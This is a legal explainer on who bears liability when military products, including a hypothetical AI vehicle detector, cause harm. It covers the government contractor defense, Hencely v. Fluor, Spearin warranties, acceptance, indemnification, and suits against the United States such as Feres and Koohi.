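Many contracts specify more than the result but less than a full design. One such contract led to *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. The Army Corps of Engineers had hired Washington Group International to clear an industrial area beside a navigation canal in New Orleans. The company dug out buried structures, refilled the holes and finished in the spring of 2005. That August, Hurricane Katrina broke through the levees and floodwalls, and two of the breaches were near the company's work. Residents and businesses sued, claiming that the company had filled the holes with unsuitable soil and packed it badly, so water seeped under the levees and undermined them.

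The company had drafted eight work plans for the Corps to comment on and approve. When it later found more buried structures, the Corps rejected its first proposal as too costly and suggested refilling the holes mainly with soil from the site. The final proposal said that the company would place the soil in layers and compact it, but that "no compaction testing will be required." The trial judge thought this record was enough for the government contractor defense and ruled for the company.

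The Fifth Circuit reversed. The Corps required only that the fill be clean, uncontaminated and not full of debris, and it could have included crushed stone, clay, silt, sand or even wood. The Corps' representative testified that he could not say for certain what was in the hole. Work plans called for two-foot layers, but the company's project manager testified that "there were no specifications for compaction." Its crews chose an excavator, a backhoe or a roller depending on the size of the hole.

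The company argued that the Corps had deliberately asked for only basic compaction, and that this was itself a precise government decision. The judges accepted that the Corps had probably made that decision, partly to save money, but still refused to protect the company. Otherwise, the government could approve general instructions, tell a court that it had been general on purpose, and shield every choice the builder made afterward. The judges used a phrase from the Second Circuit to describe the defense as a claim that "the Government made me do it," but the Corps had not made the company use this soil or this method of packing it.

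On omitted conditions, however, the Fifth Circuit accepted the rule the Ninth Circuit later applied to the Osprey. The residents complained that the Corps had given no instructions about seepage, but the judges thought this was irrelevant because specifications "need not address the specific defect alleged." Seepage was the alleged result of two design choices, the soil and the compaction method, and the Corps had to specify only those. If the Corps had prescribed a type of clay and a density, the company would probably have met this part of the test even if nobody there had thought about seepage.

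The opinion gives 95 percent of a standard density as an example of a requirement the Corps could have set. That requirement would have controlled a physical property of the soil that the residents blamed. The vehicle detector's builder might try to compare this with the 95 percent in its own contract, but that figure is a score on clear-weather images and does not control how the detector handles dust. The Ninth Circuit also distinguished between a government that required asbestos in the insulation and one that required only "a certain level of performance."

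The Fifth Circuit decided only that the company could not use the defense. It sent the case back without deciding whether the company had been careless or had caused any of the flooding.

### Warnings that the Navy did not forbid

The asbestos manufacturers lost on a second ground that would have applied even if their insulation had been military equipment. They had conceded that the Navy never prohibited them from putting warnings on it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the specifications neither required nor forbade warnings (*In re Hawaii Federal Asbestos Cases*, 1988), so the manufacturers could have warned people without breaking their contracts. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the ruling.

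The manufacturers gave no warnings until 1966. After that they put warning labels on the insulation's outer covering, but workers removed the covering during installation. People who later tore out the insulation to overhaul a ship had nothing to alert them to the dust.

Courts still apply the same distinction between designs and warnings. Law360's *Judge* (2025) reports a federal ruling in Louisiana that a shipyard could not use the defense against a claim that it failed to warn workers about asbestos. The government had required the shipyard to use asbestos, and the shipyard had followed minimum safety rules, but neither fact excused the missing warnings.

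A builder can therefore have a complete defense for its design but no defense for failing to warn about it. Even if the army had approved every part of the vehicle detector and forbidden changes, the builder could probably have attached a notice saying that nobody had tested it in dust. The bus passengers would never have seen the notice, but they could argue that the crew would have read it and held fire. The builder's position would be stronger if the army had written the operating manual and chosen its warnings, as it had for the Chinook in *Getz*.

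### The bombing at Bagram

Courts decided all of these cases before the Supreme Court issued its opinion in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* on April 22, 2026. That case concerned a contractor's services at a military base, but the opinion discusses *Boyle* at length and may change how courts apply *Boyle* to products.

In 2016, Army specialist Winston Hencely confronted the bomber Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who was walking toward a Veterans Day race. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, and the Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a much worse attack.

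Nayeb had a job on the base because of a military program called Afghan First, which required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The military interviewed him, learned that he had been involved with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. Fluor's subcontractor then hired him to work in a vehicle yard. Base rules required Fluor to escort him everywhere except at his work site and to keep him in constant view.

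Army investigators found Fluor primarily responsible. Its supervisors did not clearly understand who was in charge of Nayeb. He slept on the job and disappeared without explanation, but Fluor did not discipline him adequately. He checked out tools that his work didn't require and used them to build the bomb on the base. Fluor should have escorted him to the exit at the end of his shift, but it relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed for nearly an hour that he had not left.

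A South Carolina trial judge and the Fourth Circuit both ruled for Fluor under *battlefield preemption*, a doctrine that barred state tort claims arising from a service contractor's part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military. The Fourth Circuit derived the doctrine from the part of the Federal Tort Claims Act that preserves the government's immunity for combat activities in wartime. The court accepted that it could decide Hencely's claims without judging any military decision, but rejected them because they arose in combat.

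The Supreme Court rejected the doctrine by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that no constitutional provision or statute expressly barred the suit, and that the combat exception covers the government, not its contractors. *Boyle* did not "squarely govern," because it concerned a purchase of equipment and a different exception in the Act. Its reasoning, though, supported Hencely. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the order for the air conditioner. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans and provide logistics, but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised or let him borrow tools for a bomb.

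Thomas also rejected a broader argument that the Constitution bars any suit against a contractor working in a combat zone. He pointed to an 1804 decision that held a Navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship under unlawful orders, and to a wartime ruling that let Pennsylvania apply its milk prices to sales at a military base. Congress had expressly protected some contractors, including those that test atomic weapons, but not companies like Fluor. The Defense Department warned in 2008 that contractors should not expect "to avoid accountability to third parties for their own actions."

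The Court assumed that Fluor had broken the military's instructions, as Hencely alleged, and sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor was negligent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) reports that the ruling also displaced similar doctrines in other appeals courts, including the D.C. and Third Circuits.

The AI companies most directly affected are those that operate their systems in combat as well as selling them. If a company had run the vehicle detector alongside the crew, it might once have asked a court to dismiss the passengers' claim only because the shooting happened in combat. Now it would have to show that the passengers were challenging the military's own conduct or decision. A challenge to the crew's decision to fire would meet that test, but a challenge to the company's choice of training images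 probably would not.

### Justice Alito's dissent

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution gives control of war exclusively to the federal government, so state tort law cannot apply where it would substantially interfere with military operations. He thought this lawsuit was inseparable from the decision to employ Afghans on the base, though he did not claim that every lawsuit connected with a war zone is barred.

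Much of Alito's argument concerned the trial. Fluor had said it would blame the military, which was immune from suit and would not be in court to answer. Lawyers call this the "empty chair" strategy. Fluor would argue that officers caused the bombing by clearing a former Taliban member, and a jury would then have to judge the wisdom of Afghan First. Officers might have to testify and hand over sensitive documents. Alito also predicted that future contractors would weigh military orders against what a jury might think years later. And because the bombing took place in Afghanistan, the trial court might have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, though the majority answered that both sides had relied on South Carolina law.

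Alito pointed out that South Carolina law could make Fluor pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the military was also at fault. A similar rule would matter to the builder of the vehicle detector because it might be the only party the passengers could sue successfully, even though the army chose to use the software in dust and the crew chose to fire.

His concern about the trial is harder to dismiss than his constitutional argument. The majority's rule determines whether a claim can go ahead, but a contractor can still defend itself by attacking the military's decisions. The detector's builder would have good reason to ask why the army used the software in dust and what the crew could see. Thomas answered that Congress can change the law if it wants to prevent such trials.

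### Does approval still protect a builder?

*Hencely* leaves some doubt about whether *Boyle* protects builders that wrote their own designs and had the government approve them. The strictest wording is in the syllabus, a summary by the Court's Reporter of Decisions that is not part of the opinion. Under that wording, *Boyle* protects a contractor "only when the Government directed the contractor to do the very ..." The opinion is less clear. Thomas wrote that *Boyle* covers a "special circumstance" in which the government directed the conduct, and that the contractor must have "merely carried out" a government decision. But he also restated *Boyle*'s test in terms of specifications that the government approved, and he emphasized that nobody had "ordered nor authorized" Fluor's conduct, although authorization is a lower standard than an order.

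Lawyers have read the decision differently. The law firm Duane Morris tells federal contractors they are protected only when they faithfully carry out what the government directed. Morrison Foerster says the question is whether the contractor was "truly following orders." If courts take these words literally, they may stop following *Getz* and *Determan*, because the builders in both cases helped write the specifications.

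Miller & Chevalier, a firm that advises contractors, takes the opposite view in *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*. It argues that the majority misapplied *Boyle* and that review and approval are still enough, but it tells its clients to collect evidence that the government approved how they carry out military policies. Robert Wagman of Bracewell (2026) told a reporter that *Hencely* "does not change anything," since the case was about Fluor's own alleged negligence.

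Government approval of a design probably still protects the product's builder. *Boyle* rejected a rule that would have penalized builders for taking part in design, and the justices would presumably have said so in *Hencely* if they had meant to reverse that choice. The difference between approval and direction also shrinks once a design becomes part of a contract. The Osprey's builders helped settle the separator's requirements, but after the Navy approved the design and put it in the contract, the builders had to deliver it.

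The difference between approving a version and requiring it still matters if the builder can change the product after approval. Suppose the army approves one version of the detector, but the contract lets the builder retrain the software and install updates without asking. The army has then approved the first version without requiring the builder to keep it. If the builder could have fixed the problem with dust in the next update, it cannot easily claim that the government made it leave the problem in.

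Thomas also wrote in *Hencely* that *Boyle* would generally not bar a suit if the specifications were "silent as to the complained-of defect in the product." The Fifth Circuit had held that specifications need not address the specific defect, and *Determan* relies on the same idea. Determan's parents could have cited Thomas's sentence and argued that the Navy's specifications never mentioned the defect that killed their son.

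Whether the statements conflict depends on whether the defect was the separator's design, which the Navy's documents described in detail, or its inability to cope with reactive sand, which they omitted. Thomas probably meant silence about the design, not about the conditions it would meet. He cited the page of *Boyle* that contains the air conditioner and the stock helicopters, two examples in which the government had made no decision about the feature in question. Lower courts may also treat his sentence as a passing remark, since he didn't need it to decide a case about supervising an employee. Injured people can still quote it, as a statement from the Supreme Court, against a short Ninth Circuit memorandum.

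Lower courts have offered little guidance so far. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 summary identifies no lower-court decision that applies *Hencely* to a defective design. In May, a federal judge in Louisiana again prevented a shipyard from using the defense against claims that it failed to warn about asbestos, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Man Claiming Asbestos-Related Harm In Liability Suit* (2026). The judge found "no reason to diverge" from the same court's pre-*Hencely* rulings against the shipyard.

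A new Osprey case could produce a clearer answer. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing, Bell Textron Avoid State-Law Case Over V-22 Osprey Crash* (2026) reports that, two weeks before *Hencely*, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed claims by the estates of eight service members. The judge relied on the Death on the High Seas Act, not on *Boyle*, and allowed the estates to sue again under that Act. If they do, the builders may argue that the military approved the design, and the court would have to decide how far that approval protects them after *Hencely*.

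### Five versions of the vehicle detector

The cases in the table below differ only in how the army buys the vehicle detector. In every case the army accepts the software, the contract doesn't mention dust, and the crew fires on the bus. Where the builder answers for the harm, the passengers would still have to prove their claim under ordinary tort law.

| What the contract omits | How the army buys the detector | Closest example | Who would probably answer |
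|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, although the army reviewed the design | Engineers approve the model, its training images and the software version, and forbid changes. Nobody mentions dust. | The Osprey's separator in *Determan v. The Boeing Company* | Not the builder, if it disclosed the dangers it knew of. The passengers would have to look to the government. *Hencely* makes this less certain. |
| The method | The contract requires a score of 95 percent on clear-weather images and leaves the rest to the builder. | The U.S. Supreme Court's air conditioner | The builder |
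| Any review of the design | The army orders by name a detector that the builder already sells to mapping companies. | The U.S. Supreme Court's stock helicopters | The builder |
| The details of the method | The contract calls for training on "suitable" images, and the army decides not to check them. | The levee soil in the Fifth Circuit | The builder, even if the army was vague on purpose |
| Warnings | The army approves the whole design but neither requires nor forbids a notice about untested weather. | The asbestos insulation in the Ninth Circuit | The builder, for the missing warning but probably not for the design |

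## How do buyer and builder split the loss under their contract?

Whatever happens to the bus passengers' lawsuit, the army and the builder still have to settle who pays to repair the vehicle detector, or who bears its cost if it can't be repaired. A builder that has compensated the passengers may also want the army to reimburse it. Both questions depend first on who supplied the design.

### The sewer at the Brooklyn Navy Yard

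The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin agreed to build a dry dock in Brooklyn for $757,800. A six-foot brick sewer ran across the site, and the Navy's plans specified where to move it and what dimensions and material to use. He followed the plans, and the Navy accepted the new section. About a year later, a sudden downpour coincided with a high tide. Water backed up the sewer, broke it in several places and flooded the excavation for the dock.

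The cause was a dam in a larger sewer nearby, which sent most of the water into the new section. The city's plans and the Navy's blueprints both showed the larger sewer as unobstructed, and neither Spearin nor the officials in charge of the contract knew about the dam. Repairs would have cost $3,875, but Spearin refused to continue until the government took responsibility for the damage and for the sewers. After 15 months of investigation and correspondence, the Navy canceled the contract.

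Justice Brandeis wrote that a builder who promises to make something for a fixed price gets no extra money if the work turns out to be harder than expected. A builder who agrees to build on a particular site, for example, ordinarily bears the risk that the ground will sink. But a builder who must follow the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in them. The government had prescribed the sewer's dimensions, material and location, and had therefore impliedly warranted that a sewer built that way would be adequate. The contract also required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but those general clauses did not oblige him to research the area's history or judge whether the design would work. The Court upheld an award of $141,180.86, which covered his unreimbursed spending and $60,000 in lost profit.

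The government warrants the designs it specifies, so a builder that follows a defective one can recover all the costs that result from the defect, as the Federal Circuit noted in the Sheffield Korte stormwater dispute. A performance specification carries no such warranty.

Under *Spearin*, the buyer pays when an omitted condition defeats the buyer's own design, even if the buyer didn't know about the condition. The vehicle detector is different because the army supplied no design. If the software had scored 90 percent on the clear-weather images, the builder would have had to improve it at its own expense. But it scored 96 percent, and the builder had promised nothing about dust. The army never warranted anything, but it bears the cost of a detector that doesn't work in dust because a builder who promises a result takes on only the risk of not reaching that result.

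### Contracts that mix design and performance

Many contracts prescribe some features and leave others open. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, in a decision quoted by Cohen Seglias, said that the distinction between design and performance specifications "is not absolute." Judges look at the obligation each requirement imposes, so the *Spearin* warranty can cover some parts of the work under a contract and not others.

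The Federal Circuit's March 2025 decision in *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* shows how fine the distinction between design specifications and other requirements can be. One drawing told the builder to match an existing 18-inch foundation, while separate government calculations called for a 24-inch slab. The board that first heard the dispute thought Balfour should have asked about the inconsistency before the government awarded the contract. According to *Federal Circuit Clarifies Limits of Design Liability in GSA Contract Dispute*, a summary by the law firm WSHB, the appeals court disagreed and held that the instruction to "match existing foundations" was precise enough to be a design specification, so the warranty covered the slab. Balfour's other claims failed.

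An AI contract could easily mix design and performance requirements in the same way. Suppose the army supplies the training images, forbids the builder to use any others, and requires 95 percent accuracy in dust. The image set is a design requirement, and the score is a performance requirement. If none of the images shows dust and the builder cannot reach the score, it could argue that the army impliedly warranted that the images were adequate. A builder that had chosen its own images would not have that argument and would have to pay for better ones.

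### Information the government keeps to itself

Navy officials knew that the sewers around Spearin's dry dock had sometimes overflowed, and they did not tell him. The justices did not base their decision on that silence, but later courts made withholding such information a separate ground for recovery, known as the *superior knowledge* doctrine.

Its usual starting point is *Helene Curtis Industries v. United States* (1963). The Army ordered large quantities of a disinfectant powder that nobody had mass-produced before, for troops in Korea. The company concluded from the Army's specifications that it only needed to mix the ingredients, and it priced its bid accordingly. The Army knew that the powder would need costly grinding and that the company did not plan to grind it. When the product failed the required solubility test, the company worked out the reason for itself and sued for the cost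 of grinding. The court held that the Army should have shared what it knew.

To succeed, a builder must show that it lacked a vital fact affecting the cost or duration of its work, and that the government knew this and knew the builder had no reason to look for the fact. The builder must also show that the specification misled it or gave it no reason to inquire further, and that the government failed to supply the information. Even if the fact is classified, the government may have to give a general warning.

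The doctrine would help the detector's builder only if dust made its promised work harder. If the contract had required 95 percent accuracy over a particular desert, and the army knew from earlier trials that dust there ruined aerial images, the builder could seek the extra cost of dealing with it. The actual contract never required the software to work in dust. An army that knew about the dust and kept quiet would owe the builder nothing under this doctrine, even though sharing the information might have prevented the shooting.

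### What the buyer can still claim after acceptance

The standard inspection clause for fixed-price supply contracts makes acceptance "conclusive," with a few exceptions, unless the contract provides otherwise. The rewriting of federal procurement rules that began in 2025 has largely preserved this arrangement, although *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, by the law firm Fox Rothschild, calls the project the most sweeping in decades. The *FAR Overhaul* text still prohibits warranty clauses from limiting the government's rights over latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 46 Crosswalk*, which compares the old and new wording, shows that the main change to agencies' policy on quality requirements is from "shall" to "must."

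The army could argue that the detector's weakness in dust was a latent defect, because it existed at acceptance and the acceptance test did not reveal it, but the army would face two difficulties. First, the inspection clause refers to "defects or other failures to meet contract requirements," which seems to treat a defect as one kind of failure to meet the contract. On that reading, a product that conforms to the contract has no defect. Second, the army would have to show that a reasonable inspection would have missed the problem. A few flights over a dusty road might have exposed it, and a judge could ask why the army did not make them.

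The army would have a better chance if the builder had also made a broader promise, such as that the software would be fit for finding vehicles in a named desert. Poor performance in dust could then breach that promise, and the army could argue that its inspectors had reasonably relied on the agreed test images, which showed no sign of trouble. This argument depends on the broader promise, because a hidden weakness is a breach only if it makes the software fail a requirement in the contract.

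An express warranty gives the buyer a more direct remedy because it can require the builder to correct defects after acceptance. Warranties are optional, and contracting officers must weigh their cost against factors such as how hard it is to detect defects before acceptance and the potential harm to the government. The rules require a warranty to identify exactly which characteristics it covers. A warranty covering only the detector's clear-weather score would give the army no claim for failures in dust.

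A standard government contract clause, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (1998), frees the builder from liability for loss of or damage to government property that occurs after acceptance and results from defects in the delivered goods. This protection doesn't cover loss of or damage to the goods themselves. The version for high-value items does, so the government would bear the loss of an accepted aircraft that crashed because of a defect. Neither version protects the builder if the defect or the acceptance resulted from willful misconduct or lack of good faith by the builder's managers.

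These limits also appear to have survived the rewrite. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 46 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) keeps the subpart on contractor liability for government property, and SamSearch's *Limitation of Liability-High-Value Items*, updated in April 2026, still gives the clause in its February 1997 wording. If the detector's crew had fired on one of the army's own trucks, the army would probably have had to replace the truck itself under a contract containing the clause. The clause limits only liability for government property, so it does not affect the bus passengers.

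### False claims about an accepted product

A builder that commits fraud loses the protection of the buyer's acceptance and may also be liable under the False Claims Act. Under that law, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for government payment owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes. A private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

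Acceptance does not prevent such a case, because the lie may be the reason an official accepted the product. Suppose the detector's contract required the builder to keep the test images out of its training data. If the builder trained on them anyway and then certified compliance, its request for payment would be false even though the software did score 96 percent. A lie told to win the contract can have the same effect. If the builder's bid said the detector worked in dust when the builder knew it did not, the government could argue that this fraud made every later invoice false.

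Fraud by omission is harder to prove. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim for payment can be a misleading half-truth if it makes specific statements about goods or services but omits the company's failure to meet an important legal or contractual requirement. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. If the government pays in full despite actually knowing that the company broke a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

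The detector's builder broke no requirement about dust, so it had no such failure to disclose. Under *Boyle*, the builder would lose its government contractor defense against the passengers if its engineers had tested the software on dusty images, seen the score collapse and told nobody. That silence alone would not make the invoice false, as long as everything the builder told the army was true and not misleading.

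### The British helicopters that met their contract

Britain bought eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters at great expense and could not use them, even though they met the contract's specification. The contract was British, so *Spearin* did not govern it. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reconstructed the purchase in *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004).

In July 1995 the Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should have longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. It expected to pay £259 million for the eight and to have the first six by November 1998. Displays for the weather radar and other systems turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry could not afford that within the program's budget. It chose a hybrid combining parts of the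 old analog cockpit with new digital displays.

Before the helicopters could enter service, the ministry needed evidence that the hybrid cockpit's software met British defense standards, which called for an analysis of its documentation and code. The contract did not require this analysis, on the assumption that similarity to the Dutch avionics would provide enough evidence of safety. The assumption proved wrong because the hybrid cockpit had a unique configuration.

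By December 2001 the ministry had accepted all eight helicopters. The auditors found that the aircraft met the contract and in some cases exceeded it. Yet crews could fly them only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could see enough outside to fly without relying on the displays. These restrictions allowed only limited flight trials. One of the main avionics contractors later indicated it would give access to some software data. By then the analysis would have been slow and expensive, and it might still have failed, because the older software did not suit the techniques for checking its design.

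The contract had other gaps. The ministry had listed 100 essential elements for the aircraft, and the contract delivered 55 of them. It specified 32, and the other 23, such as the capacity to carry troops, came with the Chinook's basic design. Some of the missing 45 depended on immature technology. For most of the 45, the ministry could find no record of why it had left them out of the contract, although a lack of money seems to have played a significant part.

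In 2004 the auditors estimated that bringing the helicopters roughly up to the standard of the existing fleet would cost another £127 million. The ministry pursued a project called Fix to Field, which would have kept their special capabilities, but canceled it in March 2007 because it needed more helicopters in Afghanistan quickly. It converted the eight aircraft to a simpler standard instead. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* puts the total cost at about £422 million, 63 percent more than the original estimate. FlightGlobal reports that this figure includes interim night-flying equipment for Chinooks other than these eight.

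Boeing, which had built the helicopters, was also the prime contractor for the conversion, under a $115 million contract signed in December 2007, according to a ministry statement carried by WiredGov. The ministry paid Boeing again to make the helicopters usable, even though they had met the terms of the first contract.

In its *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee blamed the Ministry of Defence and criticized an ill-defined contract that prevented easy access to the software's source code. With fewer helicopters available, it said, British troops in Afghanistan, who were not party to the contract, made more dangerous journeys by road.

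Nobody disputes that Boeing met the contract, but accounts of the software differ. The National Audit Office's 2008 press notice, *Ministry of Defence*, states that Boeing had fulfilled its contractual obligations but that the software "did not meet" British military airworthiness standards. The 2004 report found only that nobody had been able to show that the flight instruments met the standards, which does not mean that the software was faulty. The ministry's purchase of the working helicopters had not included the evidence it needed to trust them.

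The army could be in the same position with the vehicle detector. After the bus shooting, it might want to examine the training data before letting crews use the software again. If the contract required only that the detector reach a certain score, the army may have to negotiate for access to the data and pay extra.

### Can the builder pass an injury claim back?

The Supreme Court has twice rejected the argument that the government should repay a builder for what it paid an injured outsider. Builders may find that argument especially strong when the government wrote the specification.

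On June 9, 1973, the ejection system of an F-100 fighter malfunctioned during a midair emergency and permanently injured Captain John Donham of the National Guard. Stencel Aero Engineering had made the system to government specifications, with some government-supplied parts, according to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw. Donham received a lifetime military pension and sued both Stencel and the United States. Stencel asked the government to cover anything the company had to pay him.

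In *Stencel Aero Engineering Corp. v. United States* (1977), a Supreme Court majority held that the rule barring service members from suing the government over injuries from their service also barred a manufacturer from seeking repayment from the government for such an injury. The majority reasoned that repayment would make the government indirectly pay more than the pension system allowed, and that a trial would still involve second-guessing military orders.

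The result can change with the victim's status. In *Lockheed Aircraft Corp. v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the workers' compensation law for federal civilian employees did not bar a manufacturer's claim for repayment from the government. The detector's bus passengers are civilians too, so *Stencel* would not bar the builder's claim, but the claim would still have to fall outside the exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act, including those for discretionary decisions and wartime combat.

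A builder might try contract law instead and argue that the *Spearin* warranty covers injury claims caused by the government's design. Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson, two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, made that argument when they sued the government to recover the heavy costs of defending and settling injury claims. Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996) reports that the Defense Department prescribed the formula and specified how to make and package the product. Thompson took the work only after the department threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act. The amount of a dioxin in Agent Orange could vary with how a company produced it, according to the undisputed facts set out by the Federal Circuit (1994).

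In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected the companies' claims for repayment from the government, which relied on an implied promise of indemnification and on the warranty of specifications. Lexplug's case summary, *Hercules, Inc. v. United States*, explains that the warranty guarantees only that the builder can perform the contract by following the specifications, and does not cover later claims by other people. The justices also doubted that officials had implicitly promised to repay the companies, because the Anti-Deficiency Act generally stops officials from committing money that Congress has not provided, and Congress had created specific procedures for express indemnification.

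The decision is especially harsh on Thompson, which had little choice about taking the contract. Agent Orange makers did better when they could use the government contractor defense against the injured people. Arnold & Porter describe a 2008 ruling in which the Second Circuit protected manufacturers because the government had been "plainly the agent of decision" on the chemical specifications. The government's control over a design can therefore protect a builder from an injury claim without entitling it to repayment for a claim it has settled.

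Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets a senior official agree in advance to indemnify some contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" when this would help national defense. The indemnity generally covers losses that insurance does not. The contract must define the risks, so the parties could again omit the condition that later causes harm. A clause covering "injury from firing on a wrongly identified vehicle" would probably include the bus in the dust, while one limited to exploding ammunition would not.

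The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits what builders owe without making the government repay them. The Department of Homeland Security can designate a product as an anti-terrorism technology, which caps the seller's liability at an amount of insurance the department sets. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defense applies, and only proof of fraud or willful misconduct in submitting information to the department can overcome that presumption. Both protections apply only to claims arising from an act of terrorism. They might help if the detector were guarding an American port and missed an attacker's truck in blowing dust, but not if an army crew mistakenly fired on a bus.

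Builders without either protection can buy insurance or raise their prices. After *Hencely* allowed an injured soldier's suit against the contractor Fluor to proceed, the lawyer David Panzer expected contractors to consider asking for indemnification during negotiations, and to charge the government for any risk that immunity, insurance and indemnification left uncovered (Bloomberg Law, *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, 2026). The army pays the higher price whether or not the detector hurts anyone, but indemnifying the builder costs it money only after an injury, when the bill may be far larger.

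## Can injured people recover from the government or anyone else?

If the passengers on the bus sued the army that fired on them, their suit would almost certainly fail under American law. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but the Act's exceptions and a rule added by the Supreme Court bar claims for most of the ways a military system can hurt someone.

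### Suits against the United States

If the detector had mislabeled an American truck and the crew had injured soldiers, the soldiers could not have sued the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the government is not liable to service members for injuries "incident to service." The Court decided three claims together, one over a soldier's death in a barracks fire that his family blamed on a defective heating plant, one over a death after surgery by Army doctors, and one over a towel that an Army surgeon left in a surviving soldier's abdomen.

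None of the three injuries happened in combat. The Act had an exception for combat, which suggests Congress expected that soldiers could sue over other injuries. The Court gave more weight to the benefits Congress had created for injured soldiers, and to the oddity of letting each state's tort law govern relations between soldiers and the military. Later decisions added a concern for military discipline. In 1987 four justices, led by Scalia, wrote that the Court had decided *Feres* wrongly, but they were one vote short of a majority. Congress has since let service members claim for malpractice in military hospitals through an administrative process, but has not changed the rest of the rule.

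*Feres* does not bar claims by civilians, but the Act's exceptions still can. The exception for discretionary decisions, which the *Boyle* majority borrowed to protect builders, does not cover an official who ignores a mandatory rule, because the official has no discretion to do so. The Supreme Court let a claim go ahead on that ground in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family said a federal agency had licensed it without receiving test data that regulations required. An officer who accepts the vehicle detector after testing it only in clear weather has probably made a protected choice about time and money, even if the choice was careless. The exception would not apply if the officer had skipped a dust test that a binding regulation required.

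The passengers would still lose if they were hurt abroad, because the Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), a Mexican doctor sued over his abduction from Mexico, which American drug agents had planned in California. The Supreme Court held that the exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, wherever the wrongful decision was made. The passengers therefore could not avoid the exclusion by showing that an office in Virginia had picked the test images.

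Another exception covers the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. In the leading case applying it, the crew of a computerized weapon system misidentified a civilian vehicle.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser carried Aegis, a computerized air defense system, and was helping protect oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. The ship had just fired on Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter.

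Heirs of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the ship negligently. They also sued several companies involved in building Aegis, alleging that defects in its design had contributed to the misidentification. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected both claims, though it first rejected the government's argument that courts should not review military operations. The Supreme Court had reviewed a military operation in 1900, when it ordered the return of two Spanish fishing boats that the Navy had seized.

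The claim against the government failed under the combat exception. The judges held that "time of war" means any period of significant armed conflict, even though Congress had not declared war. They thought Congress did not want troops to hesitate in battle for fear of a lawsuit. They also saw little sense in compensating a few of a war's innocent victims just because they were hurt by negligence rather than deliberate violence. The exception applied regardless of whether the crew had acted wisely or "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb."

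The companies had no immunity of their own, but the judges held that federal law displaced the claims against them. They reasoned that one purpose of the combat exception is to ensure that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in battle, and that a judgment against the companies would have created such a duty. The judges therefore didn't need to ask what the Navy had required Aegis to do or whether Aegis had done it, and the opinion discusses neither question.

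*Koohi*'s ruling for the companies is less secure since *Hencely* ended battlefield preemption. As the Congressional Research Service reads *Hencely*, combat displaces a claim against a contractor only when the contractor's conduct can be considered the government's own. The Navy fired the missile, but private companies designed Aegis, and the heirs sued them over the design. The companies could reply that *Koohi* rests on the absence of any duty to people under fire, regardless of whose instructions a contractor followed.

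The bus passengers could also argue that the facts of their case are different. The judges stressed that the Airbus had left a partly military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had failed to identify itself to the *Vincennes* as civilian, whereas a bus on an ordinary road might have done nothing comparable.

### Payments without a lawsuit

An injured soldier who cannot sue can still receive monthly disability compensation from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The payments rise with the severity of the injury, and the soldier doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If a soldier dies on active duty, the family receives a $100,000 death gratuity and may qualify for further benefits. These benefits are quicker and more certain than a lawsuit, but they don't cover pain and suffering the way a jury award can, and whoever made the mistake doesn't pay for them.

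Foreign civilians have much less recourse. Under the Foreign Claims Act, the military can settle claims for damage its forces do abroad, such as a road accident with an army truck, but the statute excludes harm from combat. Commanders can make condolence payments for combat harm as a gesture, though the law does not require them to. After an American gunship mistakenly attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military paid $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. In 2019 Congress authorized up to $3 million a year for payments to civilians harmed by American operations, but nobody can sue to demand one.

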